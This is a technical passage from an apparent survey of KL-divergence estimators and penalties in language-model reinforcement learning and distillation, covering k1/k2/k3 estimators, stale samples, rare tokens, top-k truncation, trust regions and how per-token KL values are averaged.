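In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The policy generated five answers per problem, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and every update used fresh samples.

With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. Where it was stable for Qwen, the results resembled training without a penalty, as expected if the penalty's gradient is zero. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

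Shah and colleagues tested the two stable versions on two mathematics benchmarks and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Accuracy was higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss on every test. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative advantage was 6 percent in mathematics and 19 percent in the sciences. For Llama it was 16 percent in mathematics and 4 percent in the sciences, so the advantage was larger outside the training domain only for Qwen.

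These tests measured accuracy, not behavioral drift. Shah and colleagues also tracked the forward KL over whole answers, which stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as the derivation suggests. Entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. They conclude that neither explains the difference in accuracy. Raising β lowered accuracy in both stable versions. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training without a penalty worked best.

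Using a KL estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient. When Shah and colleagues did this with Qwen at β = 0.1, k1 and k3 each outperformed k3 used only in the loss.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, by contrast, reports that training with KL in the reward collapsed in all three models tested, which had 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. The likely cause is GRPO's normalization, which subtracts the average reward of the answers to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation. If all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, their rewards differ only by β times their KL estimates. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so the penalty has the same strength however small β is. Shah and colleagues found k1 in the reward stable in runs that subtracted the average reward of the other answers but didn't divide by the standard deviation.

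*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* addresses this problem by normalizing the rewards first and then subtracting, for each token, β times the sum of k1 over that token and all later ones. With the 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat k3 in the loss on all six mathematics benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, it scored 64 percent compared with 51 percent when the model had 16 attempts per problem. Results with the smaller models were mixed. On the same test, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 41 percent with this method and 47 percent with the penalty in the loss.

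### Samples from an older policy

All of these derivations assume that the current policy generated the tokens. In practice, the policy that generated a batch may be several updates old. The average of k1 is then

KL(old policy ‖ reference) − KL(old policy ‖ policy)

which is negative once the second term exceeds the first. In the three-token example, suppose the samples came from the reference model itself. The average of k1 would be −0.085 nats, although the true reverse KL is 0.156. The average of k3 would be 0.037, less than a quarter of the true value. A negative average at least shows that something is wrong, whereas k3 is never negative and would look plausible.

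Old samples also keep the gradient of a k1 loss from averaging to zero. Minimizing the loss then lowers the probability of the sampled tokens, which pushes the policy away from the older policy that generated them, regardless of the reference model.

In an experiment on diffusion language models, the k1 estimate fell below zero while the policy was drifting. These models start from masked text and fill in the tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Computing the exact probability of an answer is impractical for these models, so Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, used a lower bound on the log-probability. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles and tried all three estimates in the loss, each computed over the whole answer.

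With k1, the reward rose at first, then swung widely and fell to zero. The KL estimate dropped sharply below zero, and the gradients kept growing. Ou and colleagues attribute the collapse to k1's zero gradient, which left the policy unconstrained. Old samples may have contributed, since each batch was used for eight updates. The lower bounds may also have introduced error, because the difference between two bounds can be negative even when the true KL is large.

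With k3, the estimate and its gradient occasionally spiked to extreme values, and the reward stayed low. k3 depends on the ratio r, which is the exponential of a difference in log-probabilities, and that difference can be large over a whole answer. Only k2, which squares the difference, gave stable training and a high reward. When Ou and colleagues replaced k3 with k2 in an older method that computes the penalty token by token, accuracy barely changed, going from 26.7 to 26.3 percent for the shortest answers. k2's advantage in this experiment therefore seems specific to whole-answer estimates.

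Training with k2 could be stable even when drift was large. In a successful run, the KL rose sharply at around step 2,500, just as the policy learned to solve the puzzles.

The standard correction for samples from an older policy is to multiply each estimate by an importance weight, the current policy's probability for the answer divided by the older policy's. Amini and colleagues show that the weighted estimates have the correct average, and that differentiating them gives the correct gradient because the old samples don't depend on the current parameters. Even k1 works in the loss with this weight, since the software differentiates the weight too.

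The weights become very noisy for long answers. If the current policy gives each of 500 tokens a probability only 1 percent higher than the older policy did, the weight for the answer is 145. Developers therefore often use a separate weight for each token, which corrects for the choice of that token but not for the prefixes at which the code computes the KL. GRPO normally applies no weight to the penalty. Tang and Munos point to another option, the squared log-ratio of the whole answer, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged even if another policy generated the samples.

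Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations with samples 5, 10 and 20 updates old, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic puzzle. None of the four has the correct gradient in this setting, but training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. It was unstable with the other two combinations and with no penalty.

### Rare tokens

An estimate with the right average can still be far off in a single batch. If the policy emits a token once in 10,000 steps, a batch of 1,000 tokens has a 90 percent chance of not containing it. Such a batch gives no measurement of how the token's probability has changed, and no gradient specific to that token.

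The error is worst for k3 when the policy has nearly stopped producing a token that the reference model would often produce. Suppose the reference model still gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, but the policy gives them 0.9899, 0.0001 and 0.01. The reverse KL is 0.34 nats. In a batch of 1,000 samples without a "no", the average of k3 is about 0.05. If "no" appears once, its k3 value is 2,891, and the average rises to 2.9. The average of k1 is close to 0.34 in both batches.

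k1 also fails when a token has become more common. If the policy has raised a token's probability from one in ten billion to one in 10,000, the exact KL is about 0.0013 nats, but both k1 and k3 are almost exactly zero in every batch that lacks the token. Even the exact value is small, because KL only weakly constrains rare behaviors, but a sampled estimate does not reveal the change until the policy produces the token. Even if the estimate is correct on average, a low value from one batch is not an upper bound on the KL, so it fails the test for a surrogate.

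Amini and colleagues measured this noise on a small scale. Their reference model was GPT-2 trained on movie reviews, and their policy was a copy trained with DPO to write positive ones. They drew 4,000 answers to each of 512 prompts and computed the estimates over whole answers. With one sample per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its extreme values came from occasional negative reviews, to which the reference model assigned much higher probability than the policy did. Amini and colleagues attribute the error in k3's average to numerical instability. Scaling the r − 1 term by the theoretically best constant, instead of 1, removed the instability, but the estimate was still no less noisy than k1.

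### Rao–Blackwellized estimation

The repair that Amini and colleagues propose is the exact next-token KL at sampled prefixes, described earlier. For M sampled answers, the estimate is

(1/M) Σ over answers Σₜ Σᵥ policy(v | x, y₍<t₎) · log( policy(v | x, y₍<t₎) / reference(v | x, y₍<t₎) )

where v runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellization, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known, here the prefix. The estimate is never negative, and it includes a token with a probability of one in 10,000 at every position, whether or not the policy draws it.

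The additional arithmetic is about one operation per vocabulary entry, while the model's final layer often needs several thousand per entry. The main overhead is still the memory for both models' full distributions.

In the movie-review experiment, the Rao–Blackwellized estimate had the same average as k1 and a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.16. Doubling the number of samples would reduce the standard deviation by about as much.

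Amini and colleagues also derived a matching gradient, which accounts for how each token affects later prefixes, and used it to train GPT-2 with RL. Reward and KL varied widely across five runs with the ordinary sampled gradient, and much less across five runs with the new one. They then trained 18 models with each gradient, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. The new gradient produced 76 percent of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, and 95 percent of such models with a KL below 5 nats. They tested only one small model on one simple task, so the size of the gain may not carry over to large reasoning models.

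The exact sum needs some care when samples come from an older policy. Common implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm used in much early RLHF work, compare the older policy with the reference model and rely on PPO's limit on each update to keep the current policy close to the older one. Amini and colleagues warn that simply replacing the sampled log-ratio in this code with an average over the older policy's next-token distribution gives a biased result.

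The exact sum also removes only the noise from sampling the next token. If a rare token leads to a very different kind of answer, the sum includes that token's probability where the answers diverge, but the KL on the text that follows enters the estimate only when the policy samples that token.

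## Divergences computed on the most likely tokens only

A *top-k divergence* compares the two models exactly on k tokens per position, usually the most likely ones under one of the models, and treats the rest of the vocabulary more crudely. It falls between a sampled estimate, which uses one token per position, and the exact sum, which uses the whole vocabulary. The k tokens are the *head*, the others are the *tail*, and the *tail mass* is the tail's total probability. With Gemma's vocabulary and an input of 1,024 positions, setting k = 32 reduces the number of values to compare from 262 million per model to about 33,000.

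The KL can be large precisely because the policy has raised the probability of tokens that the reference model almost never produces. The usual argument for truncation, that the most likely tokens hold nearly all of the probability, does not rule this out. Whether a top-k divergence reflects such a change depends on how the code handles the remaining tokens and which model's probabilities determine the top k.

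Most of the evidence comes from distillation, which trains a *student* model to match the next-token distributions of a *teacher*, usually a larger model. The formulas are the same as for a KL penalty, with the student in place of the policy and the teacher in place of the reference model.

### Three ways to treat the tail

At one prefix, let p(v) and q(v) be the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to token v. Let S be the set of kept tokens, and let P and Q be its total probability under the policy and the reference model. The tail masses are then 1 − P and 1 − Q. In the reverse direction, the three common forms are

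partial sum = Σ over v in S of p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

renormalized = Σ over v in S of (p(v)/P) · log( (p(v)/P) / (q(v)/Q) )

bucketed = partial sum + (1 − P) · log( (1 − P) / (1 − Q) )

The renormalized form rescales both heads so that each sums to 1. The bucketed form treats the whole tail as one extra token. Its relation to the exact KL is

KL(policy ‖ reference) = bucketed + (1 − P) · KL(policy's tail ‖ reference's tail)

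where each tail is rescaled to sum to 1. The last term is never negative, so the bucketed value is never above the exact KL, as the data-processing inequality also implies.

The table applies the three forms to three changes. In the first, "maybe" rises from 1 to 10 percent, as in the earlier example, and the code keeps only "yes" and "no".

| Change | Partial sum | Renormalized | Bucketed | Exact reverse KL |
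|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe" rises tenfold | −0.074 | 0.013 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Tail mass rises from 20 to 60 percent | −0.277 | 0 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| A tail mass of 1 percent moves onto one rare token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.092 |

The partial sum can be negative because it leaves out the positive terms that would balance the negative ones. As a penalty, it rewards the policy for moving probability from the head to the tail. If the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities within the head, the sum equals P · log(P/Q), where P and Q are the total probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the head. This is lowest at P = Q/e. When the head holds 99 percent of the reference model's probability, the policy that minimizes the partial sum puts 64 percent of its probability in the tail. *ResOPD* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient of the partial sum.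 When the two models agree on the head, a step of gradient descent raises the logit of every omitted token, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model even when the two match exactly.

The forward version of the partial sum has a much milder flaw. Its terms, q(v) · log( q(v)/p(v) ), grow when the head loses probability, so the sum is smallest when the tail is empty. If the reference model's head holds 99 percent of the probability, emptying the tail shifts only 1 percent.

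### Renormalization ignores tail mass

Rescaling the heads removes the negative values and the reward for leaving the head. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves that rescaling doesn't account for the missing probability, though many practitioners assume it does.

Their example has twelve tokens, of which the code keeps four. Student and teacher both give the head 80 percent of the probability, in the proportions 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Lowering the student's four kept logits by ln 6 divides their weight by six, from 0.80 to 0.133, while the tail's weight stays at 0.20. After normalization the tail has 0.20/0.333 = 60 percent of the probability instead of 20. The proportions within the head are the same as before, so the renormalized loss is still zero. The full forward KL is

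0.8 · ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.335 nats

In general, the renormalized loss depends on the student's final hidden state h, a vector with d′ entries, only through differences between kept logits. The logit of token v is w_v · h, where w_v is that token's row of the unembedding. The k kept tokens have at most k − 1 independent differences, so h can move in at least d′ − k + 1 independent directions without changing the loss. With d′ = 2,048 and k = 64, at most 63 of the 2,048 directions affect the loss. Moving h along the remaining directions generally changes the tail mass.

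Khanbayov and Kurban also compute exactly what the loss omits. For the forward KL, the gradients with respect to h satisfy

∇(full KL) = ∇(renormalized KL) + (1 − Q) · Δ_q − (1 − P) · Δ_p

Here Δ_q is the average unembedding row over the head minus the average over the tail, both weighted by the teacher's probabilities. Δ_p is the same difference weighted by the student's probabilities. Training on the renormalized loss follows only the first term on the right. The other two terms cancel when the models agree completely, but the loss does not push them toward cancelling.

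The theorem rules out a force that would restore the tail mass, but it doesn't imply that the tail mass will drift. All positions also share parameters, and the unconstrained directions differ between positions. With k = 64 and d′ = 2,048, every direction is constrained at one or more positions once there are about 33 positions. The gradient formula still holds when summed over positions, so the omitted terms don't disappear.

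Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether the tail mass drifts in practice by distilling Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps with k = 256. The teacher's tail mass was 0.022, and the student's started at 0.050. The student's rose to 0.078 under the renormalized loss and fell to 0.047 under the full-vocabulary loss. The extra probability went mostly to short, common word fragments such as "re", "pre" and "un", which often rank just outside the top 256. When the usual cross-entropy loss on the training text was added, the difference shrank, with a tail mass of 0.054 under the renormalized loss and 0.047 under the full-vocabulary loss. RL with a KL penalty usually has no cross-entropy term, so the results without it are the closer comparison.

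A larger head reduced the problem. At the end of training, the average difference between the student's and teacher's tail mass was 0.279 at k = 16, 0.143 at k = 64, 0.057 at k = 256 and 0.005 at k = 4,096. Part of this decline is automatic, because a larger head leaves less probability in the tail.

*Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) reports much larger drift with the reverse KL and k = 16. The students wrote their own solutions to mathematics problems, and the renormalized loss compared each student with its teacher on the teacher's most likely tokens. Tail mass and entropy rose steadily in all three student–teacher pairs. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from above 70 percent to below 20 percent as the tail mass grew from near 0 to about 0.7.

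They also explain why the loss can push probability into the tail. In a simplified model where every logit is a free parameter, omitted logits receive no gradient, and the gradients on the kept logits sum to zero. One training step changes the tail mass in proportion to

Cov( p̄, log p̄ ) − Cov( p̄, log q̄ )

where p̄ and q̄ are the renormalized heads and the covariances are taken over tokens drawn from p̄. The first covariance is never negative. The second is small or negative when the student's favorite tokens aren't the teacher's, so a poorly matched student tends to lose probability to the tail. Huang and Wei observed the rise mainly when the teacher was much more capable than the student and k was at most 64.

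### What a bucket leaves out

Fixing the loss with a bucket takes little computation. If the code already has normalized probabilities for the kept tokens, it can get the tail mass with one subtraction per model. When Huang and Wei replaced the renormalized loss with the bucketed one, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.4 to 38.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 10.6 to 18.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 42.2 to 44.6 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. The Qwen2.5 and Llama students gained far more outside mathematics. On multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen2.5 student scored 23 percent with the renormalized loss, about chance level, and 76 percent with the bucket. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average gain outside mathematics was less than one percentage point.

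*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) reported a smaller gain with the student's own 20 most likely tokens as the head. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.5 percent with the bucket and 45.5 percent without it, and about two thirds of the difference came from one benchmark.

A bucketed loss still ignores how probability is arranged within the tail. Suppose both models give the head 99 percent of the probability, in the same proportions. The policy has moved its entire tail mass of 1 percent onto a single token, to which the reference model gives one in a million. The bucketed loss is zero because the head and the tail mass are unchanged. The reverse KL is

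0.01 · ln( 0.01 / 0.000001 ) = 0.092 nats

If this happens at every position, the token appears in 99.3 percent of 500-token answers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), compared with 0.05 percent for the reference model. The exact KL summed over such an answer is 46 nats.

The bucketed gradient doesn't correct this kind of change either. It pushes every tail token in the same direction, in proportion to the token's own probability, and that direction depends only on the two models' tail masses and the loss as a whole. The same rule applies to a token whose probability has risen ten-thousandfold.

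A bucketed value can still yield an upper bound on the KL if the developer also knows the policy's tail mass and the smallest probability q_min that the reference model gives to any token:

KL(policy ‖ reference) ≤ bucketed + (1 − P) · log( (1 − Q) / q_min )

In the example above, with q_min at one in a million, the right-hand side is exactly 0.092 nats. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for a method that keeps enough tokens to cover 99.999 percent of the probability. With a tail mass of 0.00001 in both models and a q_min of one in a trillion, the extra term is 0.00016 nats per token, or 0.08 nats over 500 tokens. But with a tail mass of 2.2 percent, which Llama-3.1-8B had at k = 256, the extra term is about 0.5 nats per token, which makes the bound useless. The bucketed loss therefore passes the earlier test for a surrogate only when the tail mass is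 extremely small, and the developer needs to log the tail mass to check this.

### Which model chooses the head

The loss misses the rare token in that example only if the top 32 tokens are taken from the reference model. At 1 percent, the token would probably rank among the policy's top 32, and a loss computed on those tokens would include the full 0.092 nats. The policy's top k is therefore the better choice for the reverse KL. It is less suited to the forward KL, because it leaves out tokens that the policy has stopped producing.

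A common compromise is to use the union of both models' top k tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban tried this with ten tokens from each model, and the final difference in tail mass was 0.200, compared with 0.327 with the teacher's top ten alone. Their theorems cover a student-dependent head only while its set of tokens stays fixed, so they don't establish how much a changing head helps.

The choice also affects how varied the student's output becomes. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, trained a toy model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens on the forward KL. When the head consisted of the student's most likely tokens, the student's entropy depended little on k early in training with renormalization, whereas the bucket raised entropy more as k shrank. When the head consisted of the teacher's most likely tokens, the pattern reversed. So adding a bucket doesn't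 always keep the student's entropy closer to what the full KL would produce.

### How many values determine the reference distribution

A larger k narrows the range of reference distributions that fit the kept values, but someone who has the unembedding can recover the full distribution only if k is at least d + 1, where d is the width of the reference model's final hidden state. The model computes all its logits from the d entries of that state, so recovering the distribution this way requires solving for those entries, and the renormalized probabilities of k tokens give k − 1 equations for them.

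Khanbayov and Kurban checked this threshold on seven teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with d between 2,048 and 8,192. Recovery was exact to within rounding from k = d + 1 for all seven. For the three Qwen3 models, the error first fell below their tolerance at that k. For the two Llama models, it did so at k = d, because the remaining error was already tiny. They had no method for testing smaller k on the two Gemma models. At k = 256, the distribution reconstructed for Qwen3-1.7B was still 0.485 nats from the true one.

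The settings found in published distillation work, mostly between 10 and 128 tokens, were 14 to about 500 times below the threshold. The truncation matters most when code stores or transmits only the top-k values, because the exact KL can't be recovered from them later. If the reference model runs alongside training, it computes the full set of logits at every step, and the code discards those outside the top k. Storing the final hidden state instead of the top-k values preserves the full distribution.

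### Sampled corrections for the tail

*EMA Policy Gradient* adds a sampled estimate of the tail to an exact sum over the head. At each position, the code draws one extra token z from the policy's tail and computes

partial sum + (1 − P) · log( p(z) / q(z) )

The average over draws is the exact reverse KL. The gradient needs a correction, because differentiating these parts in the usual way also gives the gradient of P, which would move probability from the head to the tail. The code subtracts a term whose value is always zero but whose gradient cancels this error. The estimate and its gradient are then both correct on average at any k.

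In the bucket example, the policy's entire tail mass is on one token, so every draw from the tail returns it and the estimate is 0.092 nats at each position. Drawing separately from the tail also helps with rarer tokens. Suppose a token has a one in 10,000 probability under the policy and the tail mass is 1 percent. An ordinary batch of 1,000 generated tokens has a 10 percent chance of containing it, as before. But the token makes up 1 percent of the tail, so 1,000 draws from the tail will almost certainly include it.

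*EMA Policy Gradient* tested these estimates in RL, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine. The reference was a moving average of the policy. Average accuracy on seven datasets was 34.8 percent with the sampled estimate k3, 42.3 percent with a top-32 forward KL that included the tail correction, and 42.2 percent with the same KL without the correction. The forward partial sum has only a mild flaw, which may be why leaving out the tail made so little difference.

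Under the reverse KL, accuracy was 36.4 percent with the correct gradient and 42.5 percent when the experimenters deliberately kept the error that moves probability into the tail. The error acts like a bonus for varied output, which helped the policy explore. Task accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a penalty limits drift.

Yang and colleagues studied a variant that uses the token the policy generated instead of drawing a second one. This suits distillation systems in which the teacher returns only its top k values and its probability for the generated token. The correction then applies only at positions where the generated token lies in the tail, and it must be large enough there to compensate for its absence everywhere else, which makes the gradient jump. Even when the head holds 98.4 percent of the probability, a 30,000-token answer contains more than 450 of these jumps.

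Their method, ResOPD, reduces these jumps. It computes the bucketed gradient exactly at every position, which already accounts for the total tail mass. When the generated token lies in the tail, the method adds the difference between that token's own gradient and the one the bucket predicted. The average is still the exact reverse-KL gradient. The variance at a fixed prefix is

(1 − P) · V_tail + P · (1 − P) · ‖ μ_tail − B ‖²

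where V_tail is the variance among the tail tokens' gradients, μ_tail is their mean and B is the prediction. The older variant sets B to zero, and ResOPD sets it to the bucket's gradient, so it helps whenever the bucket predicts the tail better than zero does. In the example with the single rare token, the two tail masses are equal and the bucket predicts zero, so ResOPD would be no less noisy than the older variant.

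With only four tokens from the teacher, ResOPD reduced the gradient's total variance by 52 to 75 percent compared with using the generated token alone. When Yang and colleagues distilled a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model into a 4-billion-parameter one, ResOPD's average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 4.4 points higher than the older variant's. ResOPD also had a higher average score at each head size they tried, from 1 to 32 tokens, though by small margins.

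Both corrections assume that the policy can generate any token. In their main mathematics runs, Yang and colleagues sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens that also fell within the top 95 percent of the probability. The policy never generates tokens that such a filter excludes, so the corrections miss any change in those tokens' probabilities, however large.

### A decisive token outside the top 32

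In one tool-use experiment, omitting a tiny probability changed a model's behavior. Shen, Chen and Mao (*When Top-K Misses the Decision*, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student with two teachers. One specialized in calling software tools and the other in answering directly, and each prompt went to the appropriate teacher. Each teacher returned its 32 most likely tokens, and the loss was a renormalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL.

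In this model, a single special token begins every tool call. The answering teacher gave it an average probability of 6 in 100 million at the start of a response. That teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99 percent of the probability but included the tool-call token on only 0.4 percent of 500 prompts, and its top 256 included it on 52 percent. The tool teacher ranked the token first on every one of its prompts. Training could therefore raise the token's probability on tool prompts but almost never lower it directly on the others.

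The trained student called a tool on 14.2 percent of the prompts that it should have answered directly. When Shen and colleagues added the tool-call token, with its true teacher probability, to the loss at every position of those responses, the rate fell to 3.7 percent. When they instead added a different omitted token of similar probability, the rate was 13.3 percent, so the improvement didn't come merely from including one more token. Adding the tool-call token only at the first position hardly helped, because calls at the start of the response became rare but calls later in the response rose from 0.8 to 10.4 percent.

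The repair also lowered the share of necessary tool calls that the student made, from 91.5 to 79.1 percent, because the same parameters control both kinds of prompt. Using the union of the student's and the teacher's top 32 tokens was a milder remedy. It led to 7.4 percent unnecessary calls and 87.0 percent of the necessary ones. The head averaged 39 tokens, and training steps took 16 percent longer. This remedy also didn't require the developers to know in advance which token mattered.

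Suppose the student gives the tool-call token a probability of 14 percent at some prefix and otherwise keeps the answering teacher's proportions. The reverse KL is about 1.9 nats, but a renormalized top-32 loss that excludes the token is zero. A bucketed loss would be about 0.9 nats because the tail mass has grown from 0.01 percent to 14 percent. A bucket would thus have provided some of the missing correction, though it would have lowered the probability of every tail token along with this one.

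The pattern held in a second model family. With Llama-3.1-8B, the answering teacher's top 256 tokens never included the token that starts a tool call, while the union of the two models' top 32 tokens included it 98 percent of the time. The experiments that restored the exact token used only the Qwen model.

### The dispute over whether truncation matters

Researchers disagree about how much harm truncation does in general. Khanbayov and Kurban list five studies that found it harmless or beneficial. In one, Ryskulov and colleagues report that using stored top-k values led to nearly the same training loss as computing the teacher's top k live. Busbridge and colleagues, however, measured a validation loss 0.11 nats higher at k = 128 than at k = 32,768.

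Khanbayov and Kurban compared training on the top 1,024 tokens with training on the full distribution for five student–teacher pairs and got mixed results. For a Gemma pair, the full distribution gave a better (lower) perplexity on unseen text, at 14.3 against 15.4 for the top 1,024. For two Qwen3 pairs, the truncated version was slightly better, at 18.3 against 18.6 in one of them. The probability mass outside the top 1,024 was typically 1.2 percent for the Gemma teacher and about 0.05 percent for the Qwen3 teachers. Truncation may therefore matter mainly where the teacher's distribution is spread out, but Khanbayov and Kurban treat this as a lead because it comes from only five pairs.

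They also tried to predict the disagreement from how consistently a teacher ranks its tail tokens, but the prediction failed. In all three settings, the full-vocabulary KL on unseen text kept falling as k grew to 4,096, although the gains beyond 1,024 were less than 1 percent.

In these runs on existing text, the choice of models mattered more than k. At k = 64, the final KL ranged from 0.43 to 0.83 nats across three student–teacher pairs, a factor of 1.9. For the worst pair, raising k from 64 to 1,024 lowered the final KL by a factor of only 1.13.

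Truncation raised the KL much more when the student trained on its own text and the teacher's distribution had high entropy. At these high-entropy positions, training on the teacher's top 100 tokens gave a KL of 4.03 nats, compared with 0.59 for full-vocabulary training. At low-entropy positions, the values were 0.45 and 0.42. On-policy RL also trains on the policy's own text, so this result is more relevant to a KL penalty than the milder ones.

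Some of the dispute comes from measuring different things. Similar training losses or task scores don't show that the full distributions are equally close, nor do they reveal specific changes such as unnecessary tool calls.

### From distillation to a penalty toward a reference model

The formulas for what each loss omits hold for any two distributions, so they apply to a policy and a frozen reference model. The size of the effects may not carry over. Khanbayov and Kurban say they haven't tested KL to a frozen reference model in RL.

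Unlike a student, which begins far from its teacher, a policy begins as a copy of its reference model. In Huang and Wei's formula, the push toward the tail is zero when the two models give the head tokens the same relative probabilities. A renormalized penalty should therefore move little of a policy's probability into the tail while the policy is still close to the reference model.

But the reward can raise the probability of tail tokens, and a renormalized penalty on the reference model's top k tokens has no direct gradient to lower it again. The tool teacher in Shen and colleagues' experiment acted much like such a reward, since it kept raising the probability of a token that the other part of the loss omitted. So the distillation evidence is most relevant when training rewards something the reference model almost never does, and that is also when a developer most needs the penalty.

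### Top-k trust regions

Some RL methods use top-k divergences to limit each update rather than the total change from a reference model. These limits are called *trust regions*. Standard PPO uses only the ratio of the generated token's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding changes that take the ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this blocks a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, which moves little probability, but allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves much more.

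The replacement for ratio clipping blocks an update if it would move the token's probability further from its old value and the divergence from the policy that generated the text is already above a threshold. One version computes this divergence over that policy's 20 most likely tokens, the generated token and a bucket for the rest. A simpler version uses only two outcomes, the generated token and everything else. Both give lower bounds on the true divergence. In training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, the two versions performed about equally well and better than ratio clipping.

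This success doesn't show that the method controls rare behavior. Qi and colleagues want the probabilities of rare tokens to change more freely because that speeds up learning. With a total-variation threshold of 0.1, as in *Tmax*, the two-outcome rule would let a token's probability rise from one in a million to almost 10 percent.

Becker and colleagues compute the KL on at most 64 of the most likely tokens at each position, plus the generated token, and give all other tokens a small default probability. If the new distribution is too far from the old one, their method replaces the new distribution in the training objective with the closest one within the limit. On most of their mathematics and programming tasks, an average of 5 to 10 tokens covered 99.999 percent of the probability. A maximum of 16 tokens led to poor updates, and 256 was no better than 64.

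So few tokens may have sufficed because the text was mathematical reasoning. Khanbayov and Kurban found that on web text, an average of 3.6 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's probability lay outside its top 64 tokens. The number of top tokens that works for mathematical reasoning may therefore leave out much more probability in open-ended writing. Both trust regions also compare the policy with a recent version of itself, whereas a penalty toward the original reference model has to capture tokens whose probability rose a little in each of many updates.

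## Divergences averaged over tokens and prompts

Even an exact KL over the full vocabulary gives a separate number at every position of every answer. For 1,000 answers of 500 tokens, training code averages half a million numbers into one. Averaging takes almost no computation and makes runs easier to compare. But the bounds on behavioral drift depend on the KL summed over a whole answer to a given prompt, which can be large even when the average is tiny.

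### Formulas for pooling

Let kᵢₜ be the exact next-token KL(policy ‖ reference) at position t of answer i, Tᵢ the length of that answer, and N the number of answers, with one answer per prompt. The table applies the common formulas to a batch of two answers. One has 100 tokens and a total KL of 5 nats, all in the first five tokens. The other has 900 tokens, each with a KL of 0.001 nats.

| Pooling | Formula | Value for this batch |
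|---|---|---|
| Summed KL per answer | (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ kᵢₜ | 2.95 |
| Mean over all tokens | Σᵢ Σₜ kᵢₜ / Σᵢ Tᵢ | 0.0059 |
| Mean within each answer, then over answers | (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ kᵢₜ | 0.0255 |
| Sum divided by a fixed length L | (1/N) Σᵢ (1/L) Σₜ kᵢₜ | 0.00295 for L = 1,000 |
| Mean over selected tokens (mᵢₜ is 0 or 1) | Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ kᵢₜ / Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ | 0.0009 if the mask omits each answer's first five tokens |
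| Weighted sum | (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ kᵢₜ | 0.70 if those tokens have weight 0.1 and all others 1 |

The standard GRPO loss averages within each answer and then over answers, according to *Loss Types* in the documentation for Swift, a fine-tuning library. Lambert associates the mean over all tokens with DAPO and the fixed divisor with Dr. GRPO, two later variants of GRPO. A KL term added to the per-token loss is averaged in the same way as the rest of that loss. In the RL library verl, the user chooses the averaging formula. For the fixed divisor, verl's *Trainer Interface* recommends setting a constant, because the default is the padded answer length of the current batch. If that length changes between batches, the strength of the KL penalty also changes.

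Multiplying the mean over all tokens by the average answer length gives back the summed KL (0.0059 × 500 = 2.95 nats), as does multiplying the fixed-length version by L. The mean within each answer can't be converted this way. Multiplying it by 500 gives 12.75 nats, more than four times the true value. The same conversion can also underestimate the sum, since it would give 1.6 nats instead of 2.55 if the long answer had moved by 5 nats and the short one by 0.1.

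Exact KL terms are never negative, so if no answer is longer than T_max tokens, the summed KL is at most T_max times either kind of token mean. Both means therefore pass the earlier test for a surrogate, but with a very large constant. At the 65,536-token limit used for T_max, guaranteeing a summed KL of 0.02 nats would require a mean below 0.0000003 nats per token.

### What a mean of 0.01 nats permits

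A mean of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens adds up to the 5 nats per answer from the earlier example, enough to make certain a behavior that the reference model shows in 0.67 percent of answers. Suppose that behavior is to begin with "Bonjour" and continue in French. If the policy always begins with "Bonjour" and then matches the reference model's probabilities, every answer is in French. The KL is 5 nats at the first position and zero at the other 499, so the mean is still 0.01.

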